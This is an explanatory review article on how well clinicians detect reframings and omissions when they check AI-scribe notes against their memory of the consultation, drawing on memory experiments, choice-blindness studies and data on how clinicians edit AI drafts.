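Reviewers probably notice many shifts that change a concrete fact if they read the summary soon after the conversation. They seem more likely to miss a shift that still fits the gist of what they remember, such as "might be" becoming "is". Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which people read secretly altered versions of their own answers or statements.

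### Four kinds of reframing

The table gives a documented case of each kind. The contusion (bruise) case comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), and the other three come from the same team's audit of AI scribes.

| Kind of reframing | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| A tentative remark becomes definite | "i think you've got a little contusion" | A contusion, as a definite diagnosis |
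| The emphasis changes | Sudden weight gain is a reason to get in touch urgently | Weight gain is part of the routine booking instructions |
| A statement goes to the wrong person | The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| A withdrawn plan becomes a completed one | The clinician proposes a thumb splint, takes it back and chooses a brace | Thumb splint applied |

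A clinician wrote the note with the contusion, so it is not an AI error. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes from a public dataset with the transcripts and counted 1,030 discrepancies. Lost uncertainty was the third most common kind, after missing facts and outright errors. Doctors who are used to leaving uncertainty out of notes may see nothing wrong when an AI draft does the same, even if they remember saying "I think".

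In the weight gain example, the note mentions the right symptom and the advice to get in touch, but a patient could conclude from it that the problem can wait until the next appointment. A reviewer who checks only whether the subject came up will approve the note.

Summaries can attribute words to the wrong speaker, just as one attributed the grandmother's cancer to the wrong relative. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the visit. Anyone who later checks whether the patient knew the risks will read that he was told about them.

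The software treated the clinician's remark about a thumb splint as her final decision, although she had taken it back. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into their classification, which they had drawn from earlier research. It isn't an invention, since the clinician did mention the splint, and it doesn't turn a "no" into a "yes". All the examples come from one consultation, so the error may be rare.

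Recording an unfinished plan as finished seems to be more common. In 11 of the 142 consultations, at least one note listed a planned investigation as already done. One patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as performed by the clinic that day. In another case, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, but the note listed both as prescribed.

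A reviewer can check for some of these errors without remembering anyone's words. The doctor may remember fitting the brace, and she can look up whether the heart tracing exists. If the draft overstates how sure she was of her diagnosis, she can ask herself how sure she is now, although a test result may have changed her mind since the visit. But if the patient was the one who was unsure, or if he was talking about his grandmother, she has only her memory of what he said.

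Even with a full transcript, it isn't always clear whether a note has changed the meaning. The strict AI review by Fox and colleagues confirmed 20.7% of 135 suspected cases of a wrong person or source. It confirmed only 4.5% of 552 cases in which a note seemed to make a plan or possibility definite, the lowest share of any category. One can often argue that the firmer wording was reasonable. A reviewer working from memory has to make the same judgement without the exact words of the conversation.

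### Why a changed sentence can feel right

People usually remember the gist of what they hear but lose the wording, often within a minute. Sachs (1967) played people recorded passages and stopped each one to present a test sentence that was either identical to one they had heard or slightly different. When the test came immediately, people noticed most changes. After another 80 syllables, about half a minute of speech, they still noticed changes in meaning but were close to guessing when only the wording or grammar had changed.

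Memory for the wording of a conversation is sometimes better than that. Hjelmquist (1984) found that people could tell exact transcriptions of conversational remarks from paraphrases. People also remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than ordinary ones. But a doctor says "might" and "probably" all day, so little makes any one of them stand out.

Recognising exact wording also doesn't help much with a summary, because a summary paraphrases nearly everything. If the doctor reads "Dizziness of inner-ear origin" and thinks that she didn't put it like that, she is right, but the same is true of most correct lines in the note. She still has to work out whether the new wording changed the meaning.

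It isn't clear whether people remember a speaker's uncertainty as part of the gist or forget it along with the wording. Sachs tested large changes in meaning, such as reversing who had sent a letter to whom. Dropping a "might" also changes the meaning, but the sentence still mentions the dizziness and the inner ear. People's recall was highly accurate in the conversation experiments described earlier, but this doesn't settle the question, because those researchers gave credit for getting the gist right. They might well have given full credit to someone who recalled "she said it was the inner ear."

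Results are mixed on how well people remember who said what. In the experiments described earlier, people nearly always named the right speaker for ideas they recalled correctly. But mothers who checked altered transcripts missed most changes to how the conversation had gone, and many of those changes swapped the speakers. People may know who said the things they remember well, yet accept a wrong speaker when they read about a part of the conversation they remember only vaguely.

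### Altered versions of people's own statements

Researchers have tested this kind of check by changing people's own spoken or written statements. In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) ran three experiments with 101 people, nearly all of them students. Each person watched a film of a staged assault that lasted less than three minutes and typed a statement about it. The experimenter then secretly changed up to four details in the file.

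The researchers changed only details that the person had mentioned, and the changes were small but concrete. For example, a heavily built victim became a woman of normal build, and a man who had pushed her into a bus stop now pushed her to the ground. Later, each person read a printout of the altered statement and answered questions about ten details, including the changed ones. The interviewer might point out that the statement described the victim as of normal weight, then ask the person to estimate her weight in kilograms.

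The table shows how many of the changes people noticed while reading or during the interview. The last column adds changes they identified only afterwards, in a questionnaire that told them some people's statements had been altered.

| Delay before reading the statement | Noticed at the time | Noticed at the time or afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 minutes | 74.4% | 89.0% |
| 48 hours | 75.0% | 88.0% |
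| One month | 37.2% | 53.8% |

People did equally well after half an hour and after two days, but much worse after a month. Part of that drop could be because Sagana and colleagues replaced one of the four details in the last experiment. But detection was still significantly lower after a month when they compared only the three details that all the experiments shared.

The replacement detail is an example of a change that fits the gist. In the film, the victim's friends ride away on their bicycles, but the altered statements had them walking away with the bicycles. The story stayed much the same because the friends still left and still had their bicycles. People caught only 10% of these changes, all of them at the time, compared with 52% of the changes to the push after the same delay.

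Poor initial memory of the film can't explain the misses, since at least 97% of the details were correct before the researchers changed them. False alarms were also rare, with people wrongly suspecting 23 unaltered details across all three experiments.

A doctor who reviews a draft on the same day is most like the participants who noticed about three quarters of the changes. She may do worse than they did because she didn't write the text and nobody questions her about each altered line. But she may do better because she knows that software wrote the draft, whereas the participants had good reason to trust a statement they had typed. She also took part in the conversation, while they watched a film.

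Sagana and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that are closer to reviewing an AI summary, because someone else wrote down what people had said. Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson (2007) questioned people about a mock crime, made six changes while transcribing their answers, and then asked them to look for mistakes. Those who read the statement aloud themselves noticed 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it noticed only 15%. Listening to a draft may therefore be a poor way to check it.

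Van Bergen and colleagues (2010) also altered transcribed statements, and sometimes added new details. People noticed 55.0% of the alterations after a day and 27.5% after two weeks. Both rates are lower than that of Sagana's participants after two days, perhaps because typing a statement helps people remember what they put in it.

These experiments all replaced one fact with another, and none removed a "might" or an "I think". Reviewers could miss those removals more often, because a changed fact is probably easier to notice.

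### When people defend words they never said

People who miss a change to their choice may also give reasons for the changed version. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a change **choice blindness**. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only 26% of the switches, and some said they had liked the woman's earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none.

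The same happens with opinions. In another experiment, people rated how strongly they agreed with political and moral statements, and a trick clipboard then reversed the meaning of some. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email now appeared to agree that it should. People missed more than half of these reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said.

If reviewers do something similar, asking a doctor to justify a line won't necessarily reveal that its meaning has shifted. She could read "Dizziness of inner-ear origin" and give sensible medical reasons for the diagnosis, even though she had only suggested it as a possibility.

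Forgetting doesn't seem to be the full explanation. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), researchers altered people's answers about an event they had just witnessed, with no delay or distracting task. A majority still justified something that had neither happened nor appeared in their original answers.

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* discusses a field study that supports the same conclusion. Two strangers started conversations with passers-by in a city centre, and the passers-by later tried to pick them out of sets of photographs. When the researchers switched one of the chosen photographs, more than 40% of the passers-by failed to notice. Those who noticed the switch immediately had been no better at identifying the strangers than those who missed it. So a doctor with a good memory of the visit could still miss a reframing if she assumes the draft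 reflects what she said.

### Later memory of the altered version

Altering people's own statements can also change what they remember later. Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus (2016) named this effect **memory blindness**. It combines choice blindness with the misinformation effect, with the false detail appearing in what people take to be their own account.

*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes an experiment with 165 students who passed the attention checks. They watched a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions about it on 15-point scales. One question asked for the thief's height, on a scale from five feet seven to six feet two. After a break they saw their answers again, but the experimenters had moved three of them by four points, so a thief of five feet ten might now be six feet tall. Half of the students believed they were looking at another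 participant's answers. Later, everyone answered the original questions again.

Across both groups, students changed their answers to 61% of the altered questions and 41% of the others. When they changed an answer to an altered question, they moved towards the false version 81.5% of the time. On average, their answers moved by about one of the four points. Their memories therefore seem to have shifted partway towards the altered version, although some students may have relied on the answer they had seen most recently.

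This experiment doesn't give a detection rate. It took place online, and Cochran asked about suspicions only at the end. Only 4% of students mentioned anything specific about the study's purpose, while 36% counted as suspicious by the broadest measure. Half the sample thought the answers were someone else's, so they had no reason to compare those answers with their own.

The second experiment did measure whether people noticed a change. People watched a man steal a stereo from a car and picked him out of a six-person line-up. Some then saw a photograph of a different person from the line-up and had to explain why they had chosen him. Cochran and colleagues report that over half failed to notice the switch. When shown the line-up again, 54% of those who missed the switch changed their choice, compared with 13% of those who noticed it. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer*,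 most of the people who missed the switch and changed their choice picked the man in the false photograph.

The gap between 54% and 13% probably overstates how much noticing protects memory, because people who remembered the thief poorly would have been more likely both to miss the switch and to change their minds anyway. In the experiment in *Double misinformation and eyewitness performance* (2024), people frequently reported false details even when they had fully detected the discrepancies.

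A study of symptoms comes closer to a medical note. Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011), whose work Cochran describes, had people rate how often they experienced each of 90 psychological symptoms. The researchers secretly raised two of the ratings by two points on a five-point scale, so that "occasionally" became "all the time", and then asked people to elaborate on them. Sixty-three percent of participants accepted both changes. A week later, these people rated the two symptoms higher than comparable symptoms whose ratings had stayed the same. Those who had noticed showed no such difference.

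This matters most for patients who read their own notes. If a note describes occasional unpleasant thoughts as constant, the patient may not object and may even call them constant at the next visit. The next doctor would then hear the same thing from the patient and have less reason to suspect an error in the note.

### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Clinicians sometimes restore uncertainty. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the versions clinicians finalised. Of 713 edited passages, 29 (4.1%) contained a change in certainty. Clinicians often made the wording more cautious, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to" or "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease".

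The 4.1% is a share of the edits that clinicians made, not a detection rate. Guo and colleagues had no audio, so they could not count the overstatements that clinicians left in place. Assuming all 29 edits corrected a real shift in certainty, clinicians would have caught 73% of such shifts if the drafts contained 40, but 7% if they contained 400.

Some of the 29 edits may not have corrected an error. A doctor may prefer cautious wording, worry about legal liability, or have changed her mind since the visit. In one note, the doctor changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative, so the draft may have accurately recorded what the doctor thought during the visit.

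The 4.1% may also exclude some corrections of reframing, because clarifying whether a diagnosis was established or still under evaluation fell under a separate category, edits to diagnoses (25.9% of passages). The coders could assign a passage to more than one category, but their agreement was only moderate, so the boundary between these categories is uncertain.

Reviewers can also reframe what patients say. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often replaced patients' conversational language with standard medical phrasing. In one draft, "she's doing okay" became "patient reports stable condition", although a patient can be doing okay while her condition slowly gets worse. Clinicians also removed or rewrote patients' own explanations, such as a woman's belief that her symptoms were related to her thyroid condition. Such edits can make a note clearer and easier to use, but the next doctor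 may be unable to tell what the patient thought from what the clinician concluded.

### Differences in emphasis across many summaries

Some reframing is visible only when someone compares many summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 people from a London council and made versions that differed only in the person's gender. Several language models then summarised both versions.

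Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly than women's and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable gender differences.

A social worker who reads only the woman's summary has little chance of noticing this. She may remember that the woman has some limitations and manages her own personal care, and the summary mentions both. The emphasis looks wrong only next to the man's version, which doesn't exist in ordinary work, so even a perfect memory of the case wouldn't supply the comparison. If the difference in emphasis affects who gets help, a council could approve every summary as accurate and still underestimate women's needs.

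Rickman's models summarised written case records, so the study doesn't show whether tools that summarise conversations have the same bias. The bias might be weaker or stronger in conversations, since people describe their own needs differently from how a social worker writes about them.

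## How often do reviewers catch errors in practice?

Nobody knows how many errors reviewers catch when they check an AI summary against their memory of a conversation, because no published study seems to have planted errors in such summaries and counted how many the participants found. In studies of the most similar tasks, clinicians caught between a quarter and about 60% of omissions on average. In one of these studies, physicians caught omissions and factual errors about equally often, which suggests that omissions aren't always harder to notice.

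In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) write that hospitals count on physicians to catch the AI's mistakes, which works only if physicians are good at reviewing and actually do it. Published evaluations of AI scribes have mostly measured time savings and burnout, which don't show whether either condition is met. They also report that no study has measured whether trainee doctors notice the errors in the notes they sign.

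The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from clinicians' edits to AI drafts, reviewers' answers to questions about errors, and experiments on related tasks.

### What edits to AI drafts show

In the study of clinicians' edits described in the previous section, Guo and colleagues used software to compare 200 AI-drafted notes with the final versions, word by word. They found 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. An insertion does not necessarily restore an omission, as the hypothetical cases in the table show.

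| What the clinician does | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Remembers that the patient skips his evening tablet, and adds it | Insertion |
| Adds an old test result from the patient's chart that nobody mentioned | Insertion |
| Changes "due to" to "likely due to" | Insertion |
| Moves a sentence further down | Deletion and insertion |
| Forgets about the skipped tablet | Nothing |
| Remembers the skipped tablet but considers it unimportant | Nothing |

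Only the first of the three simple insertions restores omitted content. The second adds something that was never in the conversation, and the third corrects a reframing.

The last two rows are the bigger problem. If the doctor misses an omission, the fact is absent from both the draft and the final note, so comparing the two won't reveal it. Guo and colleagues had no audio to reveal such errors. They also didn't check whether the drafts or the clinicians' changes were correct, and they selected only notes that clinicians had edited.

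The counts also don't show how much text clinicians added or removed, because a single insertion can be one word or a whole paragraph. In an earlier analysis by the same team, final notes were slightly shorter than the drafts, so clinicians may make more insertions than deletions and still cut more text than they add.

The edits do show what clinicians pay attention to. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% had changes to tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% to symptoms, 27.3% to medication, and 17.8% to social context, such as living situation or smoking. In one example, the clinician added "lives with spouse" to a draft that had nothing about the patient's home life. She may have remembered this from the visit or already known it.

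Reviewing can also create omissions. Clinicians often shortened, moved or removed social details, such as long accounts of a patient's transport problems. Guo and colleagues suggest this may be a compromise between a complete note and a manageable one. But a doctor tidying the draft could also remove the fact that a patient skips his tablet because of the cost, even if the software had recorded it correctly.

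### Why clinicians change the drafts

Clinicians edit drafts for many reasons other than errors. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians who used an AI scribe explained their own edits and commented on examples from real notes. The table shows how many mentioned each of four broad reasons.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
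|---|---|
| Making the note more professional and quicker to read | 26 |
| Making it more complete and precise for the specialty | 25 |
| Meeting billing and legal requirements | 25 |
| Correcting factual, transcription and speaker errors | 17 |

These numbers don't measure how often each reason leads to an edit. The researchers built the interviews around kinds of edits they already knew about, which probably encouraged clinicians to mention them. Most participants also used the tool frequently, so clinicians who had given up on it are largely missing.

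The interviews confirm that clinicians notice some omissions. Clinicians described restoring questions they had asked about symptoms, discussions about future care, and negative answers that help to rule out a diagnosis. One reported usually "adding pertinent negatives that I feel the AI did not catch". Doctors ask about many of these things routinely, so they may notice that one is missing without remembering the particular conversation.

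Some of the errors clinicians described would be hard to overlook. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to talk about them. But clinicians can only describe errors they noticed, and the ones they missed may have been much less conspicuous.

Billing rules can lead clinicians to add things that nobody said. One oncologist said consent documentation has to "list everything, just to be able to bill", and oncologists said this requires much more detail than they would naturally give a patient. Some of the added detail may come from the doctor's own knowledge or the chart, which is legitimate. But if the final note says the doctor explained ten risks when she explained four, she has introduced a fabrication while reviewing the draft.

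### Notes that nobody changed

In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 143 of 960 AI-generated notes (14.9%) unchanged. The scribe's vendor could supply these data for only about an eighth of the pilot's notes, so the share across all the notes may be different.

Another pilot found a somewhat higher share. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, had clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii rate 494 of their notes. The clinicians reported that 104 notes (21.1%) needed no editing and that 2.6% needed changes to at least three quarters of the text. These figures rely on the clinicians' own judgement, though, and a clinician who misses an omission will also report that the note needed no editing.

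A doctor may leave a note unchanged because it is accurate, because she missed its errors, or because she approved it without reading it. The editing data can't distinguish between these cases. The clinicians in Hawaii also weren't necessarily relying on memory, since the vendor stored recordings and transcripts for 30 days.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of how careful a review was. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note. If a doctor adds "Skips evening tablet because of cost" to a 300-word note, she changes only 2% of the words but corrects an important omission. A doctor who rewrites a fifth of the note in her preferred style may not correct anything.

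In the Davis pilot, physicians reported a problem in about a third of the notes they rated, but they changed 85% of the notes for which editing data existed. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited at least half of all notes without finding any of the errors that the survey asked about. This suggests that many edits had little to do with errors, so an edited note doesn't prove that the reviewer found one.

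The average share of words that physicians changed also varied, from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Part of this comes from differences between specialties, since the median was 34.4% for ear, nose and throat specialists and 8.3% for family doctors. Individual habits probably explain much of the rest. Some physicians may have been far more thorough than others, but some may just have been more particular about style.

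### What reviewers notice when someone asks

A direct question may help reviewers notice omissions. The Davis physicians who reported omissions in 18% of their notes were answering a survey question about whether anything was missing. Doctors may never ask themselves this in ordinary work, so the physicians may have noticed more omissions during the survey than they normally would.

Students who had written their own notes first also noticed omissions. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026), 104 first-year medical students at Yale examined an actor playing a patient and then wrote a note about the visit. Of these, 47 volunteered to read an AI note based on a recording of the visit and then revise their own. Afterwards, 26 of the 47 (55.3%) agreed that the AI note had left out important details. Most still considered it useful, and 83% agreed that its useful content was similar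 to that of their own note.

The 55.3% is a share of students, so it doesn't measure what share of the omissions they found. A student who noticed one of six omissions could give the same answer as a student who noticed all six. Unlike most reviewers, the students could also compare the AI note with a complete note of their own, which is much easier than looking for missing facts from memory.

Even so, some students seem to have copied an omission into their own notes. A medical note usually opens with the chief complaint, the main reason for the visit. The students' course expected this to include how long the symptoms had lasted, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave the duration there. After students revised their notes, their average score for the chief complaint fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100. Fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7.

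This result is tentative because the drop was borderline significant (P = 0.05) and was one of ten comparisons. With ten independent comparisons, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such result even if the AI notes had no effect. The students' scores for the history of the illness, where a reader might also look for the duration, stayed almost the same.

Patients also review notes, usually without a recording. Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health care organisations before AI scribes became common (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, 2020). Of the nearly 23,000 who had read at least one note in the past year, about 21% reported a mistake, and about 42% of those patients considered the mistake serious.

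The 21% is a share of patients, not of notes, and many patients had read several notes. It can't be used as a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the patients missed. The most serious mistakes they reported often concerned diagnoses and medical history, which patients can often check against what they know about their own health, without remembering what they told the doctor. The main results group mistakes by subject and don't give a separate figure for omissions, so they can't show whether patients notice false statements more easily than omissions.

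### Detection rates from related tasks

Fox and colleagues collected the published figures they could find on how well people detect errors, and none comes from reviewers who had to remember a conversation.

The most relevant figure comes from a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, separate from their audit of AI scribes. The researchers planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages, which physicians then reviewed without a source document. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, which is a low rate for a safeguard. But they were reviewing messages, so their performance is weak evidence of whether a doctor would remember what a patient told her that morning.

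Clinicians miss many omissions even when they have the source in front of them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a system that marks likely errors in AI-written medical summaries. In a preliminary study with 75 reviews, clinicians who had the source text but not these marks found 50.4% of the omissions. Giving a reviewer a transcript therefore doesn't guarantee that she will find every omission.

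The reviewers may have disagreed, with good reason, that some of the sentences they "missed" belonged in the summary. A language model had decided which missing sentences were important enough to count. Bedi and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two clinicians and found agreement scores of 0.66 for medical conversations and 0.80 for hospital records, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two clinicians agreed with each other only slightly more (0.72 and 0.85).

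Fox and colleagues call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound on how well people detect omissions. This is reasonable for a reviewer who has forgotten most of the conversation, because the source text would give her far more information than her memory does. But someone who took part in the conversation has some advantages over an outsider with a transcript. For instance, she may remember that the patient seemed most worried about money and look for that first.

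Radiologists did better at finding missing words. In a study by Shen and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues cite, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of them, with a range of 42% to 92%. A reader could detect these omissions from the text itself. For example, if a report leaves out the "no" in "shows no evidence of a fracture" but concludes that the bone is intact, the two statements contradict each other. Leaving out the sentence about the skipped tablet creates no such contradiction.

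MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that each contain one error or none, provides figures for false statements. Two physicians judged whether texts contained an error, and one was correct for 81% of them and the other for 69%. These percentages include correct judgments of error-free texts, so they aren't detection rates and can't be compared directly with the figures for omissions.

| Study | What the reviewers checked | What they could compare it with | Result |
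|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted patient messages | No source document | About a quarter to a third of omissions, and of factual errors |
| Bedi and colleagues | AI-written medical summaries | The source text | 50.4% of omissions |
| Shen and colleagues | Text with missing words | The surrounding text | 61.8% of missing words on average |
| MEDEC | Clinical texts with one false statement or none | No source document | 81% and 69% of texts judged correctly |

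The tasks differ too much to average these results. None of the reviewers had to remember a conversation to find the errors, which is the main difficulty for a doctor checking a note at the end of a clinic. Her rate of catching errors could be lower than all of these for a detail the patient mentioned only once, or higher for something she remembers vividly, such as an unexpected diagnosis.

A detection rate is hard to calculate without knowing the true number of errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues describe, Bergman and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and an automated reviewer assess the same AI notes in five countries. The clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and the automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes, but most of its objections were false alarms if the clinicians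 were always right. The truth is probably in between, since earlier results showed that error counts depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is.

Review can still remove many errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition is meant to transcribe every word, and a wrong word often makes a sentence look odd. An AI summary is meant to leave things out and usually reads well, so the same reviewer may find far fewer of its errors.

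### Are omissions harder to notice than false statements?

Fox and colleagues conclude from the study of patient messages that people miss omissions, but no more often than they miss other errors. In their own experiments, AI checkers were much worse at finding omissions than false content, and Fox and colleagues suggest that this weakness may be specific to machines. They caution that the comparison with people is only indicative, because the tasks were different.

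The result counts against a simple version of the theory. If omissions were always harder to notice because they leave no text to question, physicians should have caught fewer of them in the messages too. Several publications say or suggest that omissions are harder to find, but they mostly repeat the hypothesis. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), for example, suggests that clinicians may be less likely to notice missing information than visible errors, but offers no data on what they notice.

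The message study can be reconciled with the memory experiments if physicians could notice most of the planted omissions without remembering what the patient said. For example, a physician who reads a message about a new drug may notice from her medical knowledge that it doesn't mention an important side effect, much as a reader can notice that a note lacks an expected item. In that case, there would be little reason to expect a difference between the two kinds of error.

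The rough model from the earlier section on missing facts gives a similar result if the reviewer is reading quickly and her attention is 0.4 instead of 0.8. Her chance of catching a fabrication is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and her chance of noticing a missing expected item is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.29. Both are within the range the physicians achieved. But for a missing important fact that she has to remember, the chance is only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.14. The match with the message study may be a coincidence, since other values would fit it just as well.

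The false statements may also have been unusually hard to spot. People tend to overlook plausible errors, and a wrong dose can look as normal as the right one. The two detection rates might therefore have been similar because both kinds of error were hard to spot, not because omissions are generally as easy to notice as false statements. "A quarter to a third" is also consistent with a moderate difference, because a reviewer who catches 33% of one kind of error and 25% of the other catches about a third more of the first.

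The best evidence that omissions are harder to notice still comes from memory experiments. In one by Maki, students missed more than twice as many deleted details as added ones. A reviewer without a recording is in a similar position when the missing fact is specific to her conversation. She will probably miss more omissions of this kind than conspicuous fabrications, but nobody has measured the difference. For routine items she expects in every note, there may be no difference.

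Doctors may also be used to notes that leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared clinician-written notes with transcripts and found that missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. They applied a stricter standard than most clinicians would, and a concise note can legitimately omit many facts. But a doctor whose own notes have always left out patients' money worries may not object when an AI draft does the same, even if she remembers the conversation well.

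Researchers haven't tested whether people notice a kind of omission that is especially hard for AI checkers to catch, where a fact is missing from its usual place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a penicillin allergy might be absent from the allergy list but mentioned in a paragraph about an old infection. A doctor who reads the whole note may be reassured by seeing the allergy there, but a colleague who later checks only the list will miss it.

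### Automation bias and review time

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and check it too little. Raka and colleagues argue that AI notes encourage it, because accepting a fluent draft takes much less thought than writing a note. Bala (2026) reports in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that Australia's health care safety commission has also warned clinicians about this.

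There is little direct evidence of automation bias in the review of AI notes. Bala points out that nearly 15% of the notes in the Davis pilot went unedited and argues that reliable tools tempt doctors to stop checking. But doctors who read every word would also leave many notes unchanged if the drafts were good. Talwalkar attributes the students' lower scores for the chief complaint to automation bias. This is plausible, but the drop was small and may have been due to chance.

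Reviewers who miss errors could miss even more over time, because the tool seems more reliable to them than it is. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 5% of notes and a doctor catches a third of them. She finds one serious error in every 60 notes, although the tool makes three. The error rate she sees is a third of the real one, so she may reasonably decide to check the notes less. If she catches fewer omissions than fabrications, she will also come to believe that the tool rarely leaves anything out.

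Experience may help reviewers catch errors. Talwalkar cites research on medical decision aids, including AI suggestions for reading mammograms, in which more experienced people were less susceptible to the machine's mistakes. Trainees may therefore be more likely to miss errors, and they also seem to save the most time with AI scribes. In an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians that Raka and colleagues describe, users saved an average of 13 minutes in the electronic health record per eight hours of scheduled time, while resident physicians saved 94 minutes. The residents may have had more typing to save, but some of the difference could come from less thorough review.

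Data on time suggest that many reviews are quick. In the Hawaii pilot, clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes cut the time they spent on notes from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, while their notes grew by 7%, to an average of 6,121 characters, or about 1,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading the whole note would take four minutes, leaving just over a minute and a half to correct it and do any other work in the note.

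This calculation is rough. Part of a note's text often comes from templates or earlier visits, which a doctor may not need to reread, and the averages include some notes written without the scribe. But most clinicians probably couldn't read every line carefully and then also ask themselves what else the patient had told them. A doctor in a hurry will probably skip that second step before she skips the reading, because nothing in the draft reminds her of the skipped tablet.

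## How can detection be measured when no recording exists?

To measure detection, researchers need to know how many omissions a summary contains, including those the reviewers have forgotten and so can't report. They can keep a recording that the reviewers don't see, deliberately leave things out of the summary, or compare what two participants independently report as missing. Only the comparison works for a conversation that nobody recorded, and it probably counts too few omissions.

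### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose a doctor reviews 100 AI notes that contain 40 important omissions, and she notices ten of them. Anyone who calculates her detection rate from her own reports will get 100% instead of 25%, because those reports leave out the 30 omissions she missed.

The undercount also distorts comparisons. A colleague who reviews his notes five minutes after each visit may remember more and report 20 omissions, which would make the same tool look twice as bad in his clinic. If reports of omissions fall over a year, the tool may have improved, or the doctors may have become less attentive.

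In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians reported omissions in 18% of their own AI notes. If they noticed omissions in only half of the notes that had them, the true share would be 36%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the time between visit and review could have biased the results, but argue that same-day reviews would reduce this bias. However, a quarter of the assessments came more than 21 hours after the visit.

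The physicians may not have relied on memory alone. The article doesn't specify whether they consulted a transcript or audio, and it doesn't name the scribe. But UC Davis Health's *AI scribe tool now available to all attending physicians* (2025) reports that the hospital system introduced a scribe called Abridge to a pilot group in summer 2024. Taylor's pilot ran in July and August of that year, so it was probably the same pilot.

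Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that a reviewer can highlight any text in the note to see the matching transcript passage, then play the audio. She can also search the transcript by keyword. The highlighting feature seems to predate the pilot, since Health Evolution's *Abridge*, a partner page online by May 2024, advertises it.

The physicians could probably have checked the source record, but nobody knows how many did. They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey, which is too short for much searching, although they could have searched beforehand.

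Even a physician who used these features would have found them more helpful for catching fabrications than omissions. She can highlight "denies chest pain" and see whether the transcript supports it. If the note leaves out the skipped tablet, she has nothing to highlight and would have to think of searching for "tablet" or "afford". The survey may therefore have undercounted omissions more than fabrications, even though omissions were already the most common error in it.

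The survey also counted missing information as an omission only if the physicians would have included it themselves. A doctor who never writes down patients' money worries could remember the skipped tablet and still truthfully report no omission.

### Recording the conversation without telling the reviewer

Researchers can avoid relying on anyone's memory by keeping a recording that the reviewer can't use. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, did this with notes that physicians wrote themselves. Actors posing as patients visited 36 physicians and secretly recorded the visits. The researchers compared the recordings with the physicians' notes on 105 visits.

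The physicians left 455 findings out of their notes and recorded 181 that never happened. The notes averaged 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false entries each, and 90% of them had at least one error.

These figures measure how accurately physicians write notes, not how well they review them. To measure review, researchers would need the AI draft as well as the final note and the recording. They could list the errors in the draft, then count how many the reviewer corrected and how many new ones she added. An AI scribe records the visit anyway, so researchers could keep a sealed copy with everyone's consent instead of sending in actors with hidden microphones.

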